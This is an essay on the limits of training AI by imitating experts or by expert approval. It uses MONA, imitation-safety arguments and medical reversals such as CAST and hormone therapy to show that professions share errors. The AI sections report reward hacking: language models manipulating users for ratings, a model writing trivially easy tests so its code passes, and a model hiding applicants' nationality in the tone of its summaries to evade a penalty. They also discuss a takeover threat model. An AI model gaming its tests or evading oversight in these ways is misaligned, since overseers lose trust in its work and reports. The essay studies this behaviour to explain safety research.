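# Medical reversals and entrenched expert error as limits on AI that imitates practitioners

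## Training AI to imitate experts, and how often experts turn out wrong

Developers who want an AI system to teach, treat or counsel people need a training signal that separates good conduct from bad. They can take it from results, such as whether the patient lived or the child learned to read, or from members of the profession, who can show the system what they would do or judge what it proposes to do. Signals from the profession look safer, for reasons AI safety researchers have described in some detail, but they also carry the profession's mistakes. Doctors have given many standard treatments for years before a proper trial showed them to be useless or harmful. Researchers call such a finding a medical reversal, and several teams have tried to count how often reversals happen.

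### Why results make a risky reward

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a system on results. The system, or agent, takes actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that earned the highest total more likely. A tutoring agent, for example, might be rewarded for how well its pupils are doing a year later, measured by their grades and their own reports. Good teaching would raise that reward, but so would steering pupils toward easy courses or making them so fond of the tutor that they report doing well regardless. The last two are reward hacking, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes as earning high reward in a way the designer would not want. Experimenters have already observed language models manipulating users to get good ratings.

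Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, worry especially about reward hacks that take several steps, where no single step would earn the reward on its own. An early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, and a capable agent can find plans that no human supervisor understands well enough to object to. The usual remedy is to change the reward, which works only if somebody notices the bad behaviour.

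Myopic training goes after the incentive instead. In a situation s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + γ · r(next step) + γ² · r(the step after) + …

where r is the reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets γ to 0. Each action then earns only its immediate score, and the tutor gains nothing today from a pupil it has softened up for next June.

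An AI agent scored only on the current exchange gets no credit for the later benefits of good teaching. Much of what a good teacher or therapist does looks poor in the moment, such as letting a child struggle with a sum or asking a patient to approach something they fear. The agent would score higher by giving the child the answer. Researchers have proposed two ways to recover the long-term benefits without rewarding the agent for long-run results. The agent can imitate skilled practitioners, or those practitioners can judge each of its actions in advance.

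### Copying the expert

In imitation learning, a developer fits a model to a record of situations and the action an expert chose in each. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write this record as pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on. They describe the goal as approximating the expert's policy, meaning the probability that the expert would take each possible action in each situation. For a model of a doctor, s might be the patient's notes and the conversation so far, and a the doctor's next question or prescription. The pairs need not include whether the patient got better. Similarly, a model trained on experienced teachers who hold back the answer and offer a hint learns to do the same without needing a reward based on exam results.

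Training an AI to imitate experts limits how well it can perform. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say people commonly make the mistake of expecting an imitator to outperform its expert, when the method aims to reproduce the expert's behaviour and in general isn't designed to improve on it. They add that flawed experts introduce errors into the data, which the model may repeat. Some methods limit the expert's influence to allow for this, but the developer needs some idea of how reliable the demonstrations are, which is hard to get when every demonstrator makes the same mistake.

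Safety researchers who are well disposed to imitation accept the ceiling too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) grants imitation many of the same safety benefits as its own proposal, which is to have models predict humans, but sees no reason to believe that a pure imitator would generalise beyond the ability of the people it copies. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes a cautious agent that consults a human mentor less and less over time. The main argument there for preferring it to an imitator is the hope, which the paper supports only informally, that such an agent would significantly outperform some mentors. (A theorem does give conditions under which a model of many teachers can beat each of them, chiefly when their mistakes are scattered.)

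The argument for accepting the ceiling anyway is that imitation probably won't lead to human extinction. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to distinguish from a human. Since training pushes the model toward being indistinguishable from a human, it pushes the model away from that outcome. They conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from an advanced imitator should explain carefully how the training would fail.

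Most of the accounts involve a part of the model that pursues its own goals. Cohen and Hutter respond to six of these arguments. One, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from the claim that very good prediction requires choosing where to direct attention, with accuracy as the goal. Since most goals are easier to reach with control of the world and its resources, the argument goes, the part that directs attention will try to take control. Their main reply is that this part's choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation that produces the prediction, so the simplest theory that fits its experience is that its influence ends there. A theory in which it can also act on the planet through the computer needs extra machinery that nothing in its experience supports. A planner that holds the simpler theory has no reason to plan a takeover.

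The basic safety argument seems sound for imitators that stay near situations humans have been in, but weaker further out. Almost nobody has had the chance to take over the world, so the record of people declining to do it is weak evidence about what a faithful copy would do given the chance. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, also point out that today's leading language models are not pure imitators. Developers start from a model that predicts text, train it further by reinforcement learning, and add a penalty for straying too far from the original. Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty can fail, so the safety argument for imitators does not fully apply to current chatbots.

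The more immediate problem for a medical or teaching AI is that being indistinguishable from human professionals means sharing their common errors. Such an AI would avoid doing anything no professional would do, but if nearly all professionals prescribe a harmful drug, it would prescribe the drug too.

### Asking the expert in advance

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar and colleagues keep the training short-sighted but add a second part to the score:

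score(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the ordinary immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved prospects for the rest of the task. Suppose the tutor gives a stuck pupil a hint and the pupil is annoyed. The immediate reward is low, but a good teacher who reads the exchange expects the hint to help later and gives high approval. The tutor gets its whole score immediately, and nothing that later happens to the pupil can change it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under this scheme has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

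The MONA paper tested the idea in three small environments. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on tests it had not written. The MONA agent received the same rewards, except that the reward for the code did not reinforce how it wrote the tests. It scored lower on the training measure but wrote better code.

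Another environment had the model summarise a loan application and then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, and they penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an identical English applicant's as worrying, and when the researchers swapped the nationalities its decisions changed. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality. The remaining environment was a toy grid in which an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. These tasks are far smaller in scale than a school year or a course of therapy, but the mechanism worked as the theory predicts.

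Training on approval can achieve more than imitation, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have produced, but it is still limited by what the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so MONA would probably not have found it. They accept losing such moves to exclude bad plans that are equally hard to understand. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think the risks are still limited. The method also does not stop an agent from flattering the overseer within a single step.

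The paper's examples concern agents that know more than their overseers. In medicine, the overseer may also be confidently wrong. A doctor who prescribes a useless treatment because they believe it works will approve an AI's recommendation of it for the same reason.

### Outcome evidence and outcome reward

Farquhar and colleagues insist that the overseer's approval in this scheme should not depend on observing the consequences of the agent's own action, and they tested what happens when it does. In the loan task, they let a second, frozen model (one that was no longer learning) make the decision from the agent's summary, and they used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to smuggle information to the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, even though the agent's own training was still myopic.

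But the rule covers only the consequences of the agent's own actions. Under the same paper's proposal, approval can draw on prediction markets, tournaments and "entire research projects", and an overseer is free to read every published clinical trial.

The term "outcome feedback" can refer to either outcome evidence or outcome reward. Outcome evidence is data on what happened to people after somebody used a practice, which anyone may read and weigh. Outcome reward is a training signal that developers compute from what later happened to the people the AI itself acted on. If a trial finds that a common drug shortens lives, the overseer can read it and stop approving prescriptions for the drug. The AI's behaviour then changes because of what happened to patients, but the AI took no part in the trial and could not have improved its score by tampering with it. If developers instead score each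 of the AI's prescriptions by whether that patient is alive in five years, the AI is rewarded for anything that raises the survival rate, including favouring patients who were going to live anyway.

An overseer might audit the AI's past cases and adjust future approvals to match, which brings the agent's own results back into its training, only more slowly. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of constructing approval from safer to less safe. At the safe end, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and whether the action would help. At the other end, the overseer plays the task out in the real world and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Auditing the AI's past cases falls somewhere between these.

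### Counting medical reversals

Outcome evidence matters more the more often practitioners make the same mistake. A medical reversal occurs when randomized trials find that an established practice is no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. A randomized trial assigns people to a treatment or a comparison by chance, so the groups differ only by luck and treatment. The lesser standard may be an older drug, a dummy pill or no treatment.

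The largest count of medical reversals comes from Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They found 3,017 randomized trials of a medical practice in *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. Of these, 1,373 tested new practices that doctors used only in trials, and the other 1,644 tested established practices. The established practice failed in 415 trials. The team dropped 19 of these because they were contradicted by a systematic review, a study that gathers and appraises all the research on a question by a stated method. That left 396 reversals, about 24% of the trials of established practices. (The paper gives 13%, which is the share of all 3,017 trials.) The reversals cover every branch of medicine, with heart disease the largest group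 at 20%.

Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and the team found no review for the other 78. A reversal that rests on one trial is less certain, because a single trial can mislead. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes a survey of 158 intensive-care practices in which researchers had tried to reproduce the original trial result for only 66, and more than half of those attempts disagreed with the original. A peer reviewer also asked whether some of the reversed practices had ever been in wide use. Herrera-Perez and colleagues conceded that their definition of "established", which required a guideline or proof of use outside trials, ran from "some use to near total use". An AI that imitates practitioners would pick up a practice in near total use far more reliably than one in only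 some use.

An overlapping team found a higher rate in an earlier study, *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013). They read one leading journal from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of those, 146 (40.2%) reversed the practice, 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive. It is not obvious why the rate was 40% in this study and 24% in the later one. The earlier team used a single journal and counted original articles of all kinds, not just randomized trials. The later team's check against systematic reviews explains hardly any of the gap, since the later rate would be 25% without it.

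Kacew, Haslam and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-sectional evaluation of medical reversals among National Institute of Health guideline practices*, started from official advice instead of journals, collecting 332 US recommendations from COVID-19 treatment guidelines and drug authorisations. Of these, 224 favoured a new practice. Randomized trials had tested 72 of the 224, and 25 of those 72 (35%) failed. One of the failures was hydroxychloroquine, which a later pooled analysis linked to more deaths. The recommendations were emergency measures, some only months old, so they are weaker evidence about entrenched habit than the journal counts are. The three teams also share members, including Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu, so the rough agreement of their figures is not independent confirmation.

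### Why a quarter of trials is not a quarter of medicine

These numbers do not show that doctors are wrong a quarter or 40% of the time. The main reason, according to Steven Novella, a Yale neurologist who edits Science-Based Medicine, is that researchers test an established practice because somebody already doubts it. Undisputed practices, such as setting broken legs, go untested. Novella also notes in Science-Based Medicine's *The Science of Clinical Trials* that journals may favour a striking reversal over a dull confirmation.

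The ethics of trials also contribute to the failure rate of tested practices. Novella reports that Benjamin Djulbegovic examined 860 late-stage trials and found that the new treatment beat the existing one in just over half. Djulbegovic considers that close to ideal, because if doctors could predict which treatment was better, it would be wrong to assign patients to the other. By the same logic, even a profession that made few mistakes would see a good share of its tested practices fail if it ran trials only where it was unsure.

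Other ways of counting give much lower numbers. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* followed 129 guidelines through successive editions and found 11 recommendations that a society had withdrawn and advised against without replacing them. This test is strict and depends on committees admitting their errors. Novella also cites a study of 408 trials relevant to primary care. Later research contradicted 35 of them, or 9%, a figure he finds more reasonable. But that study covers only findings that already had a randomized trial behind them, while many reversed practices had none until the trial that contradicted them. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies the reliability of medical research, told Ipaktchian (2012) that many failed practices entered medicine long ago with little or no evidence.

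Selection can also hide errors. When a whole profession shares a mistake, nobody may doubt it enough to run a trial, and an imitator would copy that kind of mistake most faithfully. Two thirds of the new COVID-19 practices were never tested in a randomized trial. In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, Howick, Koletsi and Ioannidis examined 1,567 treatments from Cochrane, a respected series of systematic reviews, and found that 94% lacked high-quality evidence for their effects. Many of those treatments may still work. The true error rate of ordinary practice could be well below 24%, though I would not rule out a higher rate in fields that rarely run trials.

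Mistakes of this kind can last for decades. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals in three cancer journals over ten years. Doctors had used the median practice for nine years before a trial overturned it, and the oldest for fifty. In that time, a practice spreads through the patient records, textbooks and guidelines that a developer would use to build an imitator. The senior doctors whom the developer would hire as overseers also learn it.

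A practice counts as reversed if it does no better than a lesser alternative, so a reversal does not necessarily show harm. Where Herrera-Perez and colleagues compared two established treatments, they counted the more expensive one as a failure unless it showed a benefit. Prasad and Cifu distinguish waste from harm in a passage that appears in Why Evolution Is True's *The fallacy of using observational study to guide medical treatment* (2021). They class the COURAGE trial, which compared drug treatment with a procedure to open narrowed arteries in stable heart disease, as a case of misplaced money and effort, and even there the procedure failed only for certain uses. An AI that copied this practice would have wasted resources. They class CAST, a trial of heart-rhythm drugs, as a case of harm to patients. For many other practices, it is unknown whether patients were harmed because, as Howick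 and colleagues found, researchers measure harms less often than benefits.

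## Heart-rhythm drugs after heart attacks

In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs to steady the heartbeat and so prevent sudden death. Their theory was plausible, and trials had shown that the drugs did steady the heartbeat. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested such drugs, and more than twice as many patients died on two of them as on a placebo. Prasad and Cifu class CAST as a case of harm to patients.

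### The theory and its weak step

A heart attack destroys part of the heart muscle. Many survivors then have extra heartbeats that start too early, in the lower chambers of the heart, and often they do not feel them. Doctors reasoned in three steps:

1. Survivors who have many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly.
2. Certain drugs suppress extra beats.
3. So giving those drugs to survivors will prevent sudden deaths.

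The first step had good support. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, in its record of the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*, cites population studies in which the extra beats predicted sudden death and did not seem to be merely a sign of a badly damaged heart. Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I*, a summary for doctors, reports that short runs of extra beats more than a week after the attack were associated with double the risk of sudden death, and more than five times the risk in patients whose hearts pumped weakly. The second step was also true, and anyone could confirm it from a recording of the heartbeat.

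The third step does not follow from the other two. Extra beats might predict death because they are a sign of a diseased heart, in which case a drug could suppress the beats without making death less likely. The drug might also do harm itself. In *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985), a survey of US university hospitals, 98% of the 65 cardiologists who replied had patients whose heart rhythm got worse on a rhythm drug.

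The count of extra beats was a surrogate outcome, meaning that researchers measured it in place of survival, the result that mattered. Surrogates appeal to researchers because they are quick and need few patients. Everyone with frequent extra beats supplies data on the first day, whereas only a few in a hundred die within the year. But a surrogate can safely replace survival only if the treatment affects survival entirely by changing the surrogate, and nobody had established that for these drugs. A few long-term trials had counted deaths, and none had found a statistically significant effect. Before it ran its pilot study, the institute listed four possible reasons. The trials might have used the wrong drugs, too few patients or the wrong patients, or treating the rhythm might not affect survival.

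The practice was common but far from universal. Researchers sent questionnaires to 1,000 US cardiologists, and about half of the 252 who replied gave rhythm drugs to patients like the ones in CAST. Their usual first choice was a beta-blocker, a different kind of drug that turned out to be safer. An AI that imitated these doctors would have given the dangerous drugs to some patients and not to others, depending on which doctor it resembled.

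### What CAST did

The institute's pilot study compared four drugs with a placebo in 502 patients between 1983 and 1985, mainly to learn which drugs suppressed the extra beats safely. CAST followed in 1987, at 27 centres. Patients were eligible if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, averaged at least six extra beats an hour on a portable recorder, and had mild symptoms or none. Their hearts also had to be pumping below normal strength, as measured by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out. This could be no higher than 55% in the first 90 days after the attack and 40% after that.

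Before the comparison began, the investigators gave each patient one or more of the study drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to see whether any worked. A drug counted as working if it suppressed 80–90% of the abnormal rhythm, according to 2 Minute Medicine, another digest for doctors. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) says that 2,309 people had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and that a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75%. Only those patients entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to stay on the drug that had worked or take a placebo. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)* (Epstein, Bigger and colleagues, 1991) describes a separate substudy of patients with partial suppression.

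This rule gave the trial the best chance of supporting the theory. By the standard cardiologists were using, the drugs had worked in every patient in the main comparison. Patients for whom the drugs did nothing were excluded, so they could not dilute any benefit.

On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data. It found "to its surprise", in the words of the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died. On placebo the figure was 22 of 725. The investigators stopped both drugs. In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch reports, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died after a mean of ten months. The excess works out as follows:

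63/755 − 26/743 = 8.3% − 3.5% = 4.8%

1 / 0.048 ≈ 21

There was about one extra death for every 21 people treated. (Sensible Medicine's *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion* gives one in 29, which matches the count of deaths and cardiac arrests from disturbed rhythm alone.) Trials stopped early because of a striking result tend to overestimate the effect. But the preliminary report's 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 1.6 to 4.5 times the placebo death rate, and even the low end is a serious harm.

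Most of the extra deaths were from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. It killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo, many of whom went into shock after another heart attack. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths. They found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure, non-fatal heart attacks or non-fatal rhythm disturbances, so doctors had no warning from milder events.

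An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the harm. A doctor treating 21 such patients would expect one or two deaths in ten months instead of one or none, all among people already at risk of dying suddenly. Comparing the results with published death rates would not have helped much either. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial: baseline predictors of mortality*, a second 1991 paper on the trial, gives a one-year death rate of 3.9% for the placebo patients, which is low compared with earlier studies of heart attack survivors. Patients who qualified for CAST were probably healthier than the average survivor, which would have hidden part of the harm from anyone without a placebo group.

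The third drug, moricizine, had not shown the same excess of deaths by 1989, so the investigators kept testing it in a second trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the design. They looked for patients at higher risk of serious rhythm disturbances, allowed a higher dose, and used a placebo from the first day, including the two weeks in which they tested whether the drug worked. During those two weeks, more patients died of heart problems on moricizine than on placebo, and the investigators stopped the trial early, seeing little chance of a long-term survival benefit. The first CAST could not have measured such an excess, because it compared the drugs with placebo only after patients had got through the test phase.

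### Judging drugs by the wrong measure

Beta-blockers show more clearly that a drug's effect on rhythm disturbances was a poor guide to its effect on survival. In 1979, a group in Nottingham found that beta-blockers had little or no effect on rhythm disturbances after a heart attack, and lost interest in them for that reason. *Effects of Prophylactic Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Teo, Yusuf and Furberg, 1993) later combined 138 trials with 98,000 patients and found that beta-blockers lowered the odds of death by 19%, while class I drugs, the family that includes encainide, flecainide and moricizine, raised them by 14%. A doctor who judged the drugs by heart-rhythm recordings would have dropped beta-blockers and kept class I drugs.

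The 14% increase across 51 trials of class I drugs was smaller than the increase in CAST. In the pooled trials, 5.6% of treated patients died against 5.0% of the others, or roughly one extra death per 150 patients. The confidence interval for the 14% increase extended down to 1%. These trials covered many drugs and ways of using them, whereas CAST's figure of one extra death per 21 patients applies to two drugs in a particular group of survivors.

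It is still partly unclear whether extra beats cause death or are only a sign of disease. *Premature ventricular contractions*, a recent review, cites a 1992 summary of the evidence which concluded that the beats do not independently increase mortality and may be markers of hidden heart disease. It also cites a 1993 review that treats them as a step between poor blood supply and fatal rhythms. CAST does not settle the question, because a drug can suppress a real cause of death and still kill more people than it saves.

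Outcome evidence changed prescribing quickly once it was published. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) report in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* that US sales of the subclass containing the two drugs fell by 75%. Avanzini found that among 38,072 Italian heart attack patients, the share leaving hospital on a rhythm drug of the classes studied fell from 11.9% in 1984–85 to 5.8% in 1991–94, and that flecainide disappeared from the prescriptions. An AI's overseer could have acted on the 1989 report at once, but an AI trained to imitate older prescriptions would have needed new data.

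Doctors may since have overcorrected. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts the official warning against flecainide for people with a past heart attack and a weak heart, but argues that doctors also applied CAST's result to heart conditions the trial didn't study. If that is right, an AI that imitates today's cardiologists would also be too cautious.

### How many people died

Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* repeats one estimate that the drugs caused tens of thousands of early deaths a year in the United States at the peak of their use. Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine* put the total at more than 50,000 over two years, as quoted by Anderson and colleagues. Nobody counted these deaths directly. The teaching material *CAST when certainty kills* makes a simple estimate by multiplying about 200,000 American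 users a year by the excess death rate in CAST, which gives about 9,000 deaths.

The estimated number of deaths depends heavily on the inputs. With the average excess death rate from Teo and colleagues' pooled trials instead of CAST's, the estimate for the same 200,000 users falls to about 1,400. At CAST's rate, 25,000 deaths a year would require more than half a million users, all as vulnerable as CAST's patients and taking drugs as dangerous as those two.

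Anderson and colleagues looked for the deaths in national statistics. US death rates from coronary disease fell in a straight line through the 1980s, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, with no bump when sales of the new drugs peaked. They calculate that an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have shown up. This is a good argument against the largest estimates for the new drugs, but one or two thousand extra deaths a year could have gone unnoticed. Deaths from older rhythm drugs could have too, because sales of the whole class changed only slowly before 1989 and a steady harm produces no bump. Some thousands of American deaths over the years of use seems a reasonable estimate from CAST and the national figures together, while tens of thousands every year is much harder to support.

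### The lorcainide trial

Nine years before CAST reported, the Nottingham group had tested a closely related drug, lorcainide. They had given up on beta-blockers and wanted a drug that did suppress rhythm disturbances. They planned a trial of about 100 patients, enough to detect a 25% fall in serious disturbances, and did not expect to learn anything about deaths. Lorcainide suppressed the disturbances, but 9 of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo.

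John Hampton, the senior researcher, later explained why this did not worry them. About 10% of all patients had died, which was roughly what they expected. They were used to odd results from small trials, and the causes of death formed no pattern. They also treated a difference in any outcome they had not named in advance as a hypothesis for another study, not a finding. Clinical researchers still follow this rule, with good reason, because anyone who checks enough outcomes will find one that differs by luck. Here, though, it let them set aside the trial's most important result. If the drug had no effect on deaths, the probability of so lopsided a split was about 1.5% (by Fisher's exact test). That is not proof, and Hampton accepts that chance may have been responsible, but it was reason enough to run the larger study.

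Other researchers could not follow up the lorcainide trial because it was not published at the time. *The Lancet* and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper immediately. The manufacturer dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons unrelated to the trial, and the group moved on to drugs that dissolve blood clots. In 1993 somebody remembered the study over coffee, and the researchers tried again to publish it. The leading journals rejected it again, and it was published only after the researchers added "publication bias" to the title.

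Publication bias is the tendency for some results to reach print more readily than others, which distorts the published record. *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research* (Dickersin and Chalmers, 2010) cites the lorcainide report and calls the under-reporting of research scientific misconduct, because patients suffer and die as a result. *Testing Treatments* blames commercial motives for the failure to report some trials of these drugs. For the lorcainide trial, the journals' lack of interest, and then the researchers' own, seem to have mattered more. An AI system trained on everything in print in 1985 would not have learned of those nine deaths.

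### What the reviews showed before CAST

Publishing the trial might not have been enough to stop doctors from using the rhythm drugs, because other published warnings had not stopped them. Testing Treatments reports that the first systematic review of the drugs, in 1983, found no evidence that they reduced deaths. Doctors went on using them for most of another decade.

Much of the other early evidence concerned lidocaine, an anaesthetic that hospitals injected in the first hours after a heart attack to prevent ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. DeSilva (1981) pooled six trials and concluded that lidocaine worked, attributing the failure of most individual trials to small numbers and inadequate dosing. Pooling trials reduces random error, but the outcome in this analysis was fibrillation, a surrogate that could not establish whether lidocaine reduced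 deaths.

Two later reviews counted deaths. In the first, a 1988 review of 14 randomized trials with about 9,000 patients, lidocaine cut the odds of fibrillation by about a third, but the odds of early death were about a third higher with the drug. The confidence interval for deaths ran from a 2% reduction to a 95% increase, so the rise fell just short of statistical significance. The reviewers concluded that even the combined trials were not good evidence of help or harm, and they asked for much larger ones. A 1989 review of eight hospital trials found a statistically significant rise in deaths.

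Iain Chalmers, a British campaigner for systematic reviews, wrote in *The true lorcainide story* (2015) that the reviews of the late 1980s "showed that anti-arrhythmic drugs were likely to be lethal" even without the evidence on lorcainide. His claim is stronger than the 1988 reviewers' own conclusion, and the 1989 result has not held up well. *Prophylactic lidocaine for myocardial infarction*, a later Cochrane review, found low-quality evidence that lidocaine makes very little or no difference to deaths. Lidocaine injections over a day or two are also a different treatment from months of flecainide tablets.

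A careful reader in 1988 could have known that no trial had shown a survival benefit from the drugs in CAST and that pooled results showed more deaths among treated patients, though not enough to establish that the drugs killed people. Because the drugs were given to people with few or no symptoms, purely to keep them alive, this would have justified withholding approval until someone ran a large trial.

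### Comparing textbooks with the running total

Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992), in *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials and recommendations*, measured how far expert advice on treating heart attacks lagged behind the trials. They used cumulative meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate trials into one estimate and recalculates it each time a new trial appears. This gave them a date by which the evidence for each treatment had become convincing. They then read the medical textbooks and review articles in English and noted what each one advised at the time.

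The longest reported delay was for clot-dissolving drugs, which restore blood flow to the heart. Pooled trials could have shown that these drugs saved lives 13 years before most experts recommended them, even for limited uses. Seven years after the evidence had settled on a reduction in deaths of about 20%, 14 reviews still left the drugs out or called them experimental. Majority support for drugs that stop blood cells from clumping into clots took ten years. Meanwhile, some experts kept recommending treatments that did not improve survival or might reduce it. The class I rhythm drugs were among the treatments with a significant harmful effect in the pooled trials.

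The dates rely partly on hindsight, because nobody was keeping a running total of the results in the 1970s. Repeating a test after every new trial also makes it more likely that a significant result will appear by chance. That worry is small for the clot-dissolving drugs because the evidence was so extensive. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, a companion paper, counts 33 trials of one of them, streptokinase, between 1959 and 1988.

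When an AI is scored on expert approval, its score depends heavily on what the expert has read. An overseer who relied on the textbooks of the early 1980s would have rejected a recommendation of streptokinase that could have saved the patient, and might well have approved a rhythm drug. Antman and colleagues concluded that expert advice lagged behind the evidence because finding and combining every trial in a field had become too specialised a job for the experts whom editors asked to summarise it. They called for better databases and statistical methods. Language models may now be able to help find and combine the trials.

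## Hormone therapy after the menopause

Cardiologists misjudged the rhythm drugs because they looked at the drugs' effect on heart rhythm rather than on deaths. Researchers studying hormone therapy avoided that mistake by following tens of thousands of women for years and counting heart attacks. They concluded that hormones protected the heart, but randomized trials then found no protection, and in the largest one women on combined hormones had more heart attacks than women on a placebo. Many doctors responded by abandoning hormones even for patients who stood to benefit, and US officials are still rewriting the warnings that followed.

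### How hormones came to look protective

Hormone therapy replaces some of the estrogen that the ovaries stop making at the menopause. It relieves hot flashes and prevents bone loss. Estrogen alone can cause cancer of the lining of the womb, so doctors add a second hormone, a progestin, for women who still have a womb. In the Harvard lecture *Target Trial Emulation*, Mittleman (2026) notes that progestins also worsened cholesterol levels. Nobody could therefore assume that the combination would affect the heart in the same way as estrogen alone.

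Most of the confidence in hormones came from cohort studies, in which researchers follow a group of people without deciding who gets the treatment. The most influential was the Nurses' Health Study at Harvard. Every two years its researchers sent US nurses a questionnaire about their hormone use, habits and illnesses, and doctors reviewed the reported cases of heart disease. According to Taubes (2007), the team reported in 1985 that women taking estrogen had a third as many heart attacks as other women. *Postmenopausal estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease*, by Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues, later examined combined therapy among 59,337 nurses for up to 16 years.

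Other cohort studies found similar results. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that pooled the observational studies and found 30% less coronary heart disease (disease of the arteries that feed the heart) among women on estrogen alone, and 34% less among women on the combination. The confidence intervals were narrow enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

US hormone prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992 and later passed 90 million a year, according to *Cardiovascular Disease in Women and the Role of Hormone Replacement Therapy*. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reports that more than one in four American women took hormones in the 1990s, on the assumption that they would also prevent heart disease and dementia. Doctors often prescribed them to women with no significant symptoms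 (*Overview of Aging, Skin Health, Estrogen, Menopause and HRT*), for whom prevention was the only reason for treatment.

### The trials

The first large test was the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS), which reported in 1998. Its investigators randomly assigned 2,763 women with coronary disease, averaging about 67 years old, to combined hormones or a placebo. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports a hazard ratio of 0.99 for coronary events over the whole trial. A hazard ratio is the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the other group, so 1 means no difference. But the ratio was 1.52 in the first year and 0.67 in the fourth and fifth. Women on hormones also had almost three times the rate of blood clots in the veins.

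Among nurses who already had heart disease, the Nurses' Health Study team also found a higher risk in those who had recently started hormones and a lower risk in long-term users. Supporters of preventive hormone therapy could still argue that healthy women were different.

The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a US government programme, tested hormone therapy directly in healthy women. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* reports that between 1993 and 1998 its investigators assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a daily pill of estrogen and progestin or a placebo. A parallel trial gave estrogen alone or a placebo to 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. According to Prentice's *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*, about 6 million American women were taking the combined regimen when the trials began,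 and about 8 million were taking estrogen alone.

On 9 July 2002 the National Institutes of Health halted the combined trial after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5, NEJM Clinician reports. The result for breast cancer had crossed the trial's safety threshold. The hazard ratio was 1.29 for coronary disease (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63) and 1.41 for stroke (1.07 to 1.85). With fuller data, the coronary hazard ratio fell to 1.24 overall, but it was 1.81 for the first year alone.

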